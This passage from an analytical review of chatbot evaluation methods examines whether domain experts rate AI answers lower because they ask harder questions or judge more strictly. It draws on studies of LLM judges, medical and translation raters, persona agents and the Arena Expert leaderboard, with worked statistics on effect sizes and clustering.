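Language models can differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, though all 12 agreed about equally well with human graders on which essays were better (correlations of 0.47 to 0.56). On a set of English essays, the models' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained people differed by about 1%. Switching to a newer version of a model could shift scores by up to 133 points. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them steadier but no less biased.

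A judge's severity can also change with the material. Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models with human raters and found that the models' severity depended partly on which group of people a comment was about. In a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on an index of general ability were generally less likely to choose the more hateful ratings (correlation 0.52). Replacing a weak judge with a strong one could therefore change the scores even if the answers were the same.

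In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper on school English essays, a language model was about as severe overall as the human expert. But a judge's severity on essays or hateful comments may not predict its severity on technical support well, so a researcher has to check each judge on the material being studied.

### Exchanging transcripts

The most complete remedy is for experts and novices to exchange transcripts and score them, which gives an average for each of the four pairings of questioner and judge. The workload is manageable. If 20 experts and 20 novices each held two conversations, they would produce 80 transcripts. If two experts and two novices read each one, that would make 320 readings, or eight per person.

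Evaluators in such a study should not score their own transcripts. A person who held a conversation knows what they needed and may have tried the advice, while a reader has only the text. If evaluators scored their own conversations for m(N,N) and m(E,E) but other people's for the remaining averages, the effect of having held the conversation would be mixed with the effect of expertise. The readers of an expert's transcript should therefore include other experts. This makes the four averages comparable but loses whatever only the original user could know.

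The exchange also includes the asker's complaints, which can lower every reader's score, as they could have lowered the blind scores in Jung and Na's study. Researchers could hide the complaints, but the system's later replies respond to them and would make less sense without them.

When full exchange is too expensive, everyone can score the same small set of transcripts as well as their own conversations. Exam boards do something similar. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, a study of the Test of Spoken English, all raters scored six shared recordings on top of their normal work. Analyses that used fewer of these recordings could still put all raters and candidates on one scale. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) also recommends a common set for all raters when most work gets only one rating. For chatbots, the shared set should include conversations by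 both experts and novices. In the invented example, the estimate of strictness would be 0.04 using only novices' conversations and 0.08 using only experts'.

### Blind rescoring

In blind rescoring, one new judge, J, scores all the conversations, so we compare m(E,J) with m(N,J). If J is equally harsh on both groups' conversations, the harshness lowers both averages by the same amount and cancels out when we subtract them. This would hold even for a difference as large as the 219 points Sunkavalli found.

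The harder problem is that the measured probing effect depends on how much the judge notices. In the example, the effect is 0.02 with a judge who notices as little as the novices and 0.06 with one who notices as much as the experts. A language model could fall anywhere in this range or outside it. Jung and Na's estimate therefore depends on what their blind judge, GLM-5, noticed, and a judge with more specialist knowledge might have found a larger or smaller effect. Researchers could find out roughly where a model judge falls by having a few experts and novices score some of the same transcripts.

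Blind rescoring also gives no clear figure for strictness, because the original gap minus the gap that the blind judge finds depends on how that judge scores. In the example, the difference would be 0.08 with a judge who scores like the novices and 0.04 with one who scores like the experts. With a judge who uses the scale differently from both groups, it might not measure strictness at all. The judge also isn't fully blind, since an expert's vocabulary often reveals who wrote the messages.

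### Fixing the task or the wording

In many experiments, including Jung and Na's, experts and novices get the same task. This removes only the part of the probing effect that comes from choosing harder problems, and the experts still judge the answers themselves. A gap in scores could therefore come from probing, strictness or both. If there is no gap, the clarity effect may have cancelled them out.

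If experts and novices have to send the same messages, any gap between their scores comes from judging or from chance differences in the model's replies. Showing everyone the same stored replies removes the chance differences and turns the experiment into a fixed-answer evaluation. This measures strictness only for the chosen messages, which may be as easy as a novice's or as hard as an expert's. If only the opening message is fixed, experts' and novices' messages can differ from the second one on.

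### Assigning tasks at random

Researchers can also collect the problems that experts and novices bring from their own work, mix them together and give each evaluator a random selection, so that both groups face equally hard problems on average. If experts' problems get lower scores than novices' problems in both groups' conversations, the choice of problem affects scores. This is the most direct way to measure that effect, which is lost when researchers fix the task.

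But a novice given an expert's problem may not understand it well enough to answer the chatbot's questions. If the conversation goes badly as a result, the low score partly reflects the mismatch between person and problem. Randomly assigning problems also leaves evaluators judging their own conversations, so it can't separate how experts ask from how they score. Nor can researchers randomise who is an expert, and experts may also be older, busier or less patient than novices.

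Researchers shouldn't rely on labels such as "expert level" to decide which problems are hard for the model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) estimated how hard each question in a difficult science test was for 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

The best design would assign problems to evaluators at random, let them talk to the system freely, and then have other experts and novices score the transcripts. Random assignment would show how the problem affects scores, and having other people score the transcripts would separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the judging.

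### How to read an effect of 0.24

Even a well-designed study needs enough data to distinguish a real gap from chance. In Jung and Na's first pair of models, d was 0.24, based on 120 expert sessions and 105 novice sessions. (Here a positive d means that experts gave lower scores.) If all the sessions were independent, the standard error would be

$$SE(d)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_E+n_N}{n_E n_N}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_E+n_N)}}=\sqrt{\frac{225}{12{,}600}+\frac{0.0576}{450}}\approx 0.134.$$

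The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate. A study would need about 270 independent sessions in each group to detect a true effect of 0.24 four times out of five.

The effect is also small when expressed as a probability. A random novice session outscores a random expert session about 57% of the time, as with the d of −0.25 in the earlier example. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 49% and 64%.

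The second pair of models gave a d of 0.17, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.43. Averaging the two results gives 0.21, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.39, which just excludes zero. That interval again assumes independence, but both runs used the same personas and tasks.

### Fifteen personas, not 225 independent sessions

The 225 sessions in the first run came from only eight expert personas and seven novice personas. A persona that tends to give low scores will do so across its 15 sessions, so counting them as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which treat the sessions from each persona as a related group, or *cluster*, and adjust more the more correlated those sessions are. There would be no adjustment if the sessions were unrelated, but if they were perfectly correlated,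 there would effectively be only 15 observations, and the interval for d would run from about −0.8 to 1.3.

Jung and Na's data seem close to the unrelated end. They estimate that lasting differences between agents account for only 0.3% of the variation in scores with the first pair of models and 1.0% with the second, while differences between tasks account for 29% and 24%. Because every persona did the same tasks, differences between tasks don't affect the comparison between experts and novices, which makes it more precise than the simple formula suggests.

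We can allow for both facts by averaging each persona's 15 scores and comparing the eight expert averages with the seven novice averages. Using Jung and Na's estimates of the variation for the first pair, the interval for d would be about −0.01 to 0.49, almost the same as before. But 32 agents are too few to estimate the differences between agents precisely, and a share of about 4% would also be compatible with their data. With that share, the interval would widen to about −0.09 to 0.57. Both intervals include zero, so neither gives firm evidence of an effect.

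Researchers with the original scores could instead use a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the gap each time. Each sample should be made up of whole personas, with all their sessions, which is how clusters are handled in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results. With so few personas, even the bootstrap could be misleading. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals can fail when there are few data points or clusters, and suggests a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

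More sessions from the same 15 personas would give more precise estimates of how those personas score, but generalizing to experts and novices requires more personas, or preferably more people.

### Why less than 1% of the variation is no contradiction

Jung and Na report that expertise explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. This may look inconsistent with a d of 0.24, but the two figures describe nearly the same result. For two groups, the share of variation that lies between them is

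$$\frac{pq\,d^2}{1+pq\,d^2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of sessions in each group. With 120 and 105 sessions, $pq$ is about 0.249, and the result is 1.4%. It is small mainly because the formula squares d.

Jung and Na's figure also includes the 17 intermediate personas, which supplied more than half the sessions. Their mean score was close to the overall mean, so including them lowers the share to about 0.9%. Jung and Na also use omega squared, which subtracts the variation between groups expected by chance. With three groups and 480 sessions, this lowers the share by about another 0.4 percentage points. The second pair of models had a smaller d, so its share would be smaller still.

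Expertise can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variation in scores. That share depends on how many of the sessions came from experts. If only 1% did, the same d of 0.24 would explain 0.06% of the variation. The share also describes individual sessions, which are very noisy, whereas a gap of 0.03 between the averages of two large groups could matter to a developer choosing between similar systems.

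Most of the variation, 71% to 75%, remains after accounting for agents and tasks. Jung and Na call this "residual interaction" and take it as evidence that each agent probes the system from a different angle. But in the main experiment each agent did each task only once with each pair of models, so a low score might mean that the agent was especially good at exposing weaknesses on that task, or that the system happened to give a poor reply. Telling these apart would require each agent to repeat each task several times. On the one task that all the agents did repeat, their first and second scores were almost unrelated, which suggests that luck played a large part.

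## Whether experts score the same answers lower

When experts and other people rate the same fixed answers, experts can't probe the model with their own questions, so comparing the scores can show whether experts are stricter. Many of the panels are small enough for chance to affect the results. Most of these comparisons come from medicine. Experts give much lower scores than other people in some studies, and about the same or higher scores in others.

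In *ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery*, Frodl, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that specialists scored GPT-4's answers much lower than other people did. Four specialists and 13 other people, about half of them doctors from other fields and the rest laypeople, rated its answers to 12 questions about kneecap problems. They scored each answer out of 10 for coherence, thoroughness, style and overall quality. The specialists' average total was 29.3 out of 40, compared with 35.3 for the others. This is a Cohen's d of roughly −1, several times the size of the gaps between Jung and Na's agents.

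A medical degree alone made little difference to the scores. Across the 12 questions, scores from doctors in other fields averaged about 35 points and those from laypeople about 34, so only the knee specialists scored differently. We therefore have little reason to expect a technology executive to judge health advice as a specialist would, though Jung and Na counted one as an expert on their health tasks.

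The gap also grew with the difficulty of the question. The specialists scored about 4.5 points below the others on basic questions and about 7.5 points below on advanced ones, while the others gave both kinds the same marks. On what to do after dislocating a kneecap once, the specialists scored the answer slightly higher than the others did (34 points against about 32). On a comparison of two kinds of ligament surgery, they gave the answer 23 points, while the others gave it 33 or 34. We can't conclude much about any single question from four raters, but raters who are just harsh should be harsh on easy questions too. It seems more likely that the specialists noticed faults in the answers to difficult questions that the others missed. The two-by-two comparison of askers and judges would measure this interaction between question and judge.

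The scores are harder to interpret because the specialists had helped write the questions and sort them into basic and advanced. They knew which answers were likely to be weak and may have compared each one with an answer they already had in mind.

### Who finds the errors

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, looked at errors more directly. They compared a German drug information centre's replies to 70 consecutive queries from hospital staff, nearly all physicians, with those of ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. Three evaluators read both replies to every query and noted whether each contained any factual error.

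| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with an error | Physicians' answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year of experience) | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced (4 years) | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert (23 years) | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert reported the most errors, but the beginner found errors in more of the chatbot's answers than the colleague with four years' experience did. With only one person at each level, we can't separate the effect of experience from personal habit, and the beginner may just have been a suspicious reader. The three also agreed rather poorly about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

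The expert was stricter than the beginner with both the chatbot and the physicians, finding errors in 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's answers and 11 points more of the physicians'. The evaluators could have been prejudiced against the chatbot, since they recognised its answers at least 98% of the time despite the attempt to hide their origin. A developer who saw only the chatbot's results might wrongly conclude that expertise exposes a weakness particular to AI.

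The evaluators' comments show that some of these faults were omissions, and people can reasonably disagree about what an answer has to include. Even a count of errors therefore depends somewhat on the evaluator's standards.

The extra errors had little effect on the scores. All three evaluators gave the chatbot's information a median of 2 out of 5 and the physicians' a median of 5, though the expert's scores for the chatbot were spread a little lower. For quality of language, the expert's median was one point lower than the beginner's for both the chatbot and the physicians. A junior doctor can presumably tell whether a paragraph reads well, so this difference looks more like the result of a stricter standard than of a better ability to spot mistakes.

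### Noticing a fault and minding it

Experts who score the same answers lower than novices do may be noticing more faults or judging the same faults more harshly. The difference matters to a developer because a wrong dose can hurt a novice who doesn't notice it, whereas an answer that an expert marks down as vague may be all the novice wanted.

Researchers could tell better detection from higher standards by showing novices the faults that experts listed and letting them score the answer again. Suppose an expert gives an answer 0.60 and a novice gives it 0.80, then lowers it to 0.65 after reading the expert's list. Detection would account for 0.15 of the gap and standards for the remaining 0.05. Some of the drop might only be deference, so other novices should read a list of invented faults, which would show how far any criticism lowers a score. Researchers could also include answers that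 independent specialists have checked and found faultless. If experts still score these lower than novices do, they must have higher standards, because the answers contain no faults to detect.

Frodl and Krichevsky did neither of these things, but translation research has the advantage that evaluators often mark each error before giving a score. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators judge English-to-Russian translations by seven machine systems and one human. In-house raters, who had good English but didn't need translation experience, judged the same translations. The professionals marked 4.66 errors per segment (about a paragraph), and the in-house raters marked 3.34.

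Yet the professionals gave higher overall scores for all eight sources of translations, averaging 78 out of 100 against 71. Both groups marked about 1.7 major errors per segment, so most of the extra errors the professionals found were minor. So experts can notice more errors and still give higher scores, perhaps because they know how little some errors matter.

This comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because the groups had different instructions. The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately, and Popov and colleagues averaged the two, while the in-house raters gave a single score on a scale that emphasised how much of the meaning was preserved. The professionals also spent a median of 6.3 minutes per segment on each system, compared with 2.5 for the in-house raters. In an earlier evaluation of the same translations for an annual machine translation competition, raters who typically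 took 34 seconds found an average of only 0.65 errors and gave an average score of about 87. Some of the professionals' advantage in finding errors may therefore come from extra time, not skill.

### What laypeople miss

Laypeople can also miss things that a questionnaire asks about directly. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines when GPT-5.6's replies to upset people endorsed the person's own account, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators and 94 members of the public recorded whether each form of endorsement was present and, separately, how strong it was. Recording these separately is a good way to distinguish failing to notice an endorsement from judging it by a different standard.

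When both annotators had found endorsement, most lay raters also found it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both had found none, most lay raters agreed in 86% of cases. The public also rated replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-like replies contained more endorsement.

Still, this is only part of an explanation for lower expert scores. The annotators didn't rate helpfulness, so we don't know whether they would have marked the endorsing replies down. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since sometimes the other person is to blame. The annotators also agreed only moderately about which replies were endorsing (a kappa of 0.40, on a scale like Krippendorff's alpha).

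Missing a fault has more serious consequences in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026). The questions came from people whose partners had used technology to spy on or harass them, or were based on such people's accounts. Two researchers with experience of the field checked 268 answers from four chatbots and rated 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In several answers, for example, the chatbot recommended a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address, as protection against spyware. This sounds like sensible advice, and a reader has to know that the spyware is already on the phone to see why it won't work.

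Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 survivors of such abuse how confident they would feel in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The survivors' ratings didn't differ detectably between the answers the researchers had approved and those they had found flawed. This fits the idea that laypeople overlook faults, but there are other explanations. Only 22 of the answers in the survey had the researchers' full approval, too few to reveal a modest difference. The survivors also weren't asked whether the advice was good, and a person can feel able to follow bad advice. And the researchers had checked each answer against about three authoritative sources, so their advantage in finding faults didn't come only from what they already knew.

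The survivors also recognized the danger of provoking the abuser, and their comments mentioned this fear 72 times. The lack of a warning about it was one of the researchers' most frequent complaints. The survivors knew about the danger from experience, and a simple division into experts and laypeople leaves out that kind of knowledge.

*How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008) compared generalists with specialists as judges of search results on specialised topics. The generalists gave shallower, less accurate ratings and often seemed to give up and rely on surface features such as matching keywords.

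### Different standards, not just higher ones

Asking people what they want before they see an answer lets us observe their standards separately from their ability to detect failures. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, did this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and people who had used services like theirs. Participants read a request to a chatbot, wrote criteria for a good answer, and revised them after seeing three answers.

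The experts set stricter criteria for content. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein, while a lay participant asked for foods high in fibre. Many answers would meet the lay participant's criterion but not the dietitian's, even if both read them perfectly.

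However, the lay participants wanted short answers with clear headings, price comparisons, and diagrams to explain the mathematics. None of the teachers asked for visual aids. So a long, correct answer might please an expert but irritate a layperson. Whether experts give lower scores on average therefore depends on what is wrong with the answers. Chatbots tend to produce tidy text, so they probably meet lay standards more easily than a dietitian's thresholds.

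### When the gap depends on the text

The largest panels are in creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 judgements from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. The readers chose the better of two short passages in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

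When the models worked from a prompt, the two groups disagreed sharply. Going by the reported odds ratios, the trained readers chose the model's passage for writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works. After that, the trained readers chose the model's passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%, so both groups preferred the model and the gap between them shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison using majority votes, in which the gap fell from 38.7 points to 6.7 after fine-tuning.

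General harshness can't explain these results, because a reader who dislikes everything still has to choose one of the two passages. The trained readers must have noticed or cared about something that the prompted models did and the human writers didn't. Clichés seem to be part of it, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found that they accounted for some of the trained readers' dislike of recognisably artificial prose. Fine-tuning removed many of these habits, along with much of the disagreement.

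The size of the strictness effect therefore depends partly on the system being tested. A developer who measured it on last year's model could badly misjudge it for this year's, even with the same evaluators. The three models in this study are now old, so neither gap is a good estimate for current models.

### Law professors, and specialists who gave higher scores

Experts can also favor AI answers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions that a first-year student might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others, then judged pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student.

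The sixteen judges made 2,918 comparisons. When comparing a professor's answer with a model's, they preferred the model's 75% of the time, and all sixteen preferred the models' answers overall. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which had access to the course textbook.

The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no extra research. These limits may have made their answers worse, though students at office hours rarely get answers prepared with much more time or research.

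This study has no novice judges, so it can't show whether professors are stricter than students. A professor could prefer the model's answer to a colleague's and still give it a lower mark than a student would. But Salinas and colleagues measured each professor's strength by how often their own answers won, and found no sign that stronger professors were harder on the models. If better knowledge of contract law exposed serious flaws in the models' answers, the best professors should have chosen those answers less often than other professors did.

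A study of inflammatory bowel disease contradicts the usual expectation more directly. De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*, asked six specialists in the disease and six other gastroenterologists to score answers to 25 common patient questions, some written by ChatGPT-4 and some by human specialists. The specialist judges gave an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the others 3.95 (d ≈ 0.4). The paper's discussion describes the specialист judges as more critical, but their average score was higher. One possible reason for the higher scores is that specialists can recognise a correct answer with confidence, while judges less sure of the facts avoid giving the top score. But the averages pool human and AI answers, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the AI answers.

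Sometimes the disagreement is limited to one aspect of an answer. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, also about bowel disease, physicians thought doctors' answers were more accurate than ChatGPT's, and patients thought the reverse. Neither group saw a difference in overall quality, and both found ChatGPT's answers more complete. A single overall score would have hidden the disagreement about accuracy. Even experienced physicians sometimes prefer AI answers to those of other physicians. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians at every level of experience did so on average.

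### Large enough to matter, in either direction

We can compare these gaps with Jung and Na's by dividing each one by the length of its scale. A negative number means the experts scored lower.

| What the evaluators scored | Experts | Others | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers on knee surgery | 29.3 of 40 | 35.3 of 40 | −0.17 |
| Stored translations | 78 of 100 | 71 of 100 | +0.07 |
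| Stored answers on bowel disease | 4.32 of 5 | 3.95 of 5 | +0.09 |
| Agents' own conversations (Jung and Na) | 0.807 of 1 | 0.837 of 1 | −0.03 |

Strictness alone would be enough to produce Jung and Na's whole gap of 0.03, even if its effect were only a fifth as large as in the knee surgery study. But if experts scored the same answers higher, as the bowel disease specialists did, the conversations would have to lower the experts' scores by about 0.12 to leave that gap. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much of a small interactive gap comes from probing and how much from strictness, or even whether experts score the same answers lower or higher.

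The table also makes the studies look more comparable than they are. Raters use a five-point scale differently from a hundred-point one, and some studies give experts and non-experts different scales. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, experts scored the answers between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, while ten patients judged them trustworthy in 100% of cases. Because the scales differ, these results could reflect a large difference in strictness or none.

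Small panels are another problem, because doctors disagree a great deal. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated answers about these diseases. The reliability of a single clinician's ratings was 0.109, and that of the five clinicians' average was only 0.379, where 1 is perfect. Replacing one or two of the four knee specialists might have changed the result considerably.

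Finally, human experts' strictness may be a poor guide to how strict persona agents or model judges are. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five language models scored assessments of merchants' risk more generously than 26 payment-industry experts did on nearly every criterion. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with a model judge 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Newer models may agree with experts more often, but we can't say how strict Jung and Na's agents are until they score a shared set of stored answers.

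## Whether experts ask harder questions, and whether systems do worse on them

Experts who score stored answers cannot choose the questions. When they can, there is fairly good evidence that they ask harder questions than novices do, at least in some professions. It is much less clear that systems do worse on these questions, partly because the experts who ask them usually judge the answers too.

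### What professionals ask about

The largest comparison comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Its contributors have free access to many models for their own use, at work or at home. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 583,043 opening messages from a single year and took each contributor's latest job title from their résumé. A job title is better evidence of expertise than a guess based on someone's writing, though it doesn't show how good they are at the job.

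Every group of professionals asked harder questions about its own field than other people did. Questions classed as highly difficult made up 61.2% of those medical professionals asked about medicine and 50.7% of those legal professionals asked about law. The gap between professionals and everyone else was smaller in software.

Professionals and the public also asked about different subjects. Healthcare professionals sent 11% of the health questions, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and less than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. Legal professionals sent about 4% of the legal questions, but 17% of the requests for help with pleadings, motions and briefs. Members of the public were more likely than lawyers to ask about immigration.

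These questions are clearly more specialised, but that doesn't make them harder for a chatbot. Someone asking about a visa may not know which facts matter, and their question could easily be harder to answer well than a lawyer's request to tidy up a draft motion. Gu and colleagues used difficulty labels for the questions but didn't check how often models failed at each level. Such labels can be a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model, as in the science test that NIST analysed. So the Scale data support the claim that experts ask harder questions in the everyday sense, but they don't show whether those questions are harder for models.

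### How scientists tested a system on their own papers

In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists planned their questions to a system as tests. Ten of them each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. One designed questions at several levels, from basic accuracy up to synthesis and reasoning. Another tried to make part of a question easy and part very hard, which they called "swinging for the fences". A third wrote deliberately misleading questions to see whether the system would show confirmation bias.

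The study had 188 questions, including 68 from an earlier phase. Only nine asked the system to confirm or deny a fact. The largest group, 29 questions, challenged assumptions or looked for bias in the research, and another 28 compared methods or asked how to improve them. The instructions partly shaped this mixture, since they invited "probing questions" of several kinds and required three of each scientist's twelve questions to draw on all three papers. The study also included no novices, who might have written equally demanding questions with the same instructions.

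Questions about methods, critical evaluation, practical implications and the wider context of the research drew the most errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the system struggled most with this kind of higher-order reasoning. However, these four types made up 106 of the 188 questions, so they would have drawn the most errors even if every question had been equally likely to go wrong. The study also breaks down the errors within each type, which shows how the system failed on that type but not how often.

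Some very simple questions went wrong too. When a scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the system explained that it works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and left out diffraction. Any novice could have asked that question. The scientist's knowledge mattered because he or she could see that the answer was wrong, which is a strictness effect. (The system ran on Mixtral, an old model small enough for the researchers' own computers, and a current model would be unlikely to make this mistake.)

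Another scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", although the system only engages in a crash. The model failed to see that a crash can't be nominal operation. This hidden contradiction makes the question hard. Including one on purpose takes background knowledge, but a novice could do it by accident, and novices probably build false assumptions into their questions quite often.

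### Novices who sounded like experts

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* gives a good reason not to estimate a question's difficulty from its length and technical terms alone. Its researchers first looked at 1,198 ordinary queries to a company's AI assistant. As expected, experts wrote longer sentences than intermediate users, used nearly twice as many of the product's technical terms, and got higher ratings from a language model that judged how expert each query sounded.

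The pattern reversed in the exam described earlier, in which novices often pasted in the questions. Their queries were nearly twice as long as the experts' and contained an average of 1.97 technical terms, compared with 1.22. The language model rated the novices' queries at 0.67 and the experts' at 0.44 on a scale from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert). There were five novices and four experts, so the exact figures don't mean much.

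If a novice and an expert both paste in the same exam question, the query difficulty is the same. But an expert who already suspects the answer may send only a short query to check it, and the experts in this study mainly used the assistant as a sanity check. Such a query could be easier or harder than the full question, depending on what the expert leaves out.

Wording was a poor guide to expertise even in the ordinary queries. Each query was rated 0, 1 or 2, and the experts' queries averaged 0.528, so at least 47% of them must have been rated 0, the rating for a novice. Real experts often ask plain questions, which a filter that looks for expert language will miss.

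### How Arena Expert chooses its prompts

Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, now uses such a filter on a very large scale. Visitors to its website send a message, or *prompt*, to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and Arena turns the votes into ratings. In November 2025 it launched a separate ranking, Arena Expert, based on prompts that seem to come from people at the forefront of their field.

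LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a method in which a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads only the prompt and decides whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert in that subject. The model accepts about 5.5% of prompts. Nobody checks the user's profession or knowledge, and LMArena expects the labels to be noisier than those from human experts. An Arena help page describes the prompts as "created by expert contributors", but the method can't establish that experts wrote them.

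The new filter is stricter than an older one for hard prompts, which had seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and complexity, and counted a prompt as hard if it met at least six. When LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced that category, about 20% of a million prompts qualified, and by late 2025 about a third did. But about three in ten expert prompts don't count as hard, and these are typically advanced questions on non-technical subjects.

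LMArena's own examples show how difficult the labelling is. One prompt labelled expert is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist, which an economics student could have copied from a problem sheet. A question about enforcing an adjudication order in India is labelled hard but not expert, although a lawyer might well ask it.

### Why a rating can rise while performance falls

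Expert prompts separate models more than ordinary prompts do. The ratings of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 66 on hard prompts and 56 on prompts of all kinds. LMArena used equal numbers of votes for this comparison because smaller samples can produce wider spreads by chance.

In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' ratings on general and expert prompts, after adjusting for the style of their answers. The contrast between the two ratings was clearest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1. Opus scored 1460 on general prompts and 1545 on expert prompts, while Grok scored 1465 and 1440.

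It would be natural to conclude that Opus did better on expert prompts than on general ones, and Grok worse. But the ratings only describe how the models compare with each other. They come from a *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

By this formula, Opus should win about 49% of votes against Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave both predictions unchanged. The overall level of the ratings is therefore arbitrary, so comparing levels between the two lists can't show whether expert prompts are harder.

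An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that two models each give a satisfactory answer to 80% of general prompts. Voters choose the satisfactory answer when there is only one, and otherwise they pick at random. The models will then win equally often and have the same rating. Now consider two possible results on expert prompts:

| | Model A satisfactory | Model B satisfactory | A's share of votes | A's lead in rating |
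|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Expert prompts, first case | 60% | 40% | 60% | 70 |
| Expert prompts, second case | 95% | 75% | 60% | 70 |

In the first case, both models do much worse on expert prompts. In the second, A does better, B does slightly worse, and their average success rate rises from 80% to 85%. The votes are the same in both cases because A's share of them depends only on the gap between the two success rates, which is 20 percentage points each time. If the leaderboard keeps the average rating fixed, A gains 35 points and B loses 35, even in the first case, where A's success rate falls by a quarter.

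The published figures fit this account. LMArena gives the average change from general to expert ratings for six companies, which together have 99 models on the list. Weighted by number of models, these changes average only about +3. A relative scale would tend to give an average near zero however hard the prompts were, so this figure doesn't show that models perform equally well on expert and general prompts. LMArena also labels the expert scores in its charts as "adjusted", which is another reason not to draw conclusions from their level.

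A direct test would judge answers against an absolute standard. LMArena has released 5,000 conversations with expert prompts. Researchers could give the same model these prompts and a sample of ordinary ones, then ask specialists whether each answer is acceptable, without telling them which set the prompt came from. If a smaller share of the answers to expert prompts were acceptable, the model would be doing worse on them in the way the probing claim requires.

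### When the voters change too

The person who writes a prompt on Arena also votes on the answers, so a ranking based on expert prompts has different voters as well as different questions. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' "higher standards", which is closer to an effect of stricter judging than of probing.

General harshness can't explain the votes, just as it couldn't explain the readers' choices between literary passages, but a better ability to recognise errors could. Suppose that two groups of voters judge the same answers to the same questions, and that A's answer is better than B's 65% of the time. If the first group always recognises the better answer, it will choose A 65% of the time, giving A a lead of about 108 points. If the second group recognises it only half the time and otherwise guesses, it will choose A 57.5% of the time, giving A a lead of about 53 points.

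Thinking models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models had a median loss of 9. This suggests that expert prompts require more reasoning. It could also be that thinking models make fewer mistakes on every kind of prompt, and that the people who write expert prompts are better at noticing them. Neither explanation easily accounts for the best performer, Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without thinking and only about 52 with it.

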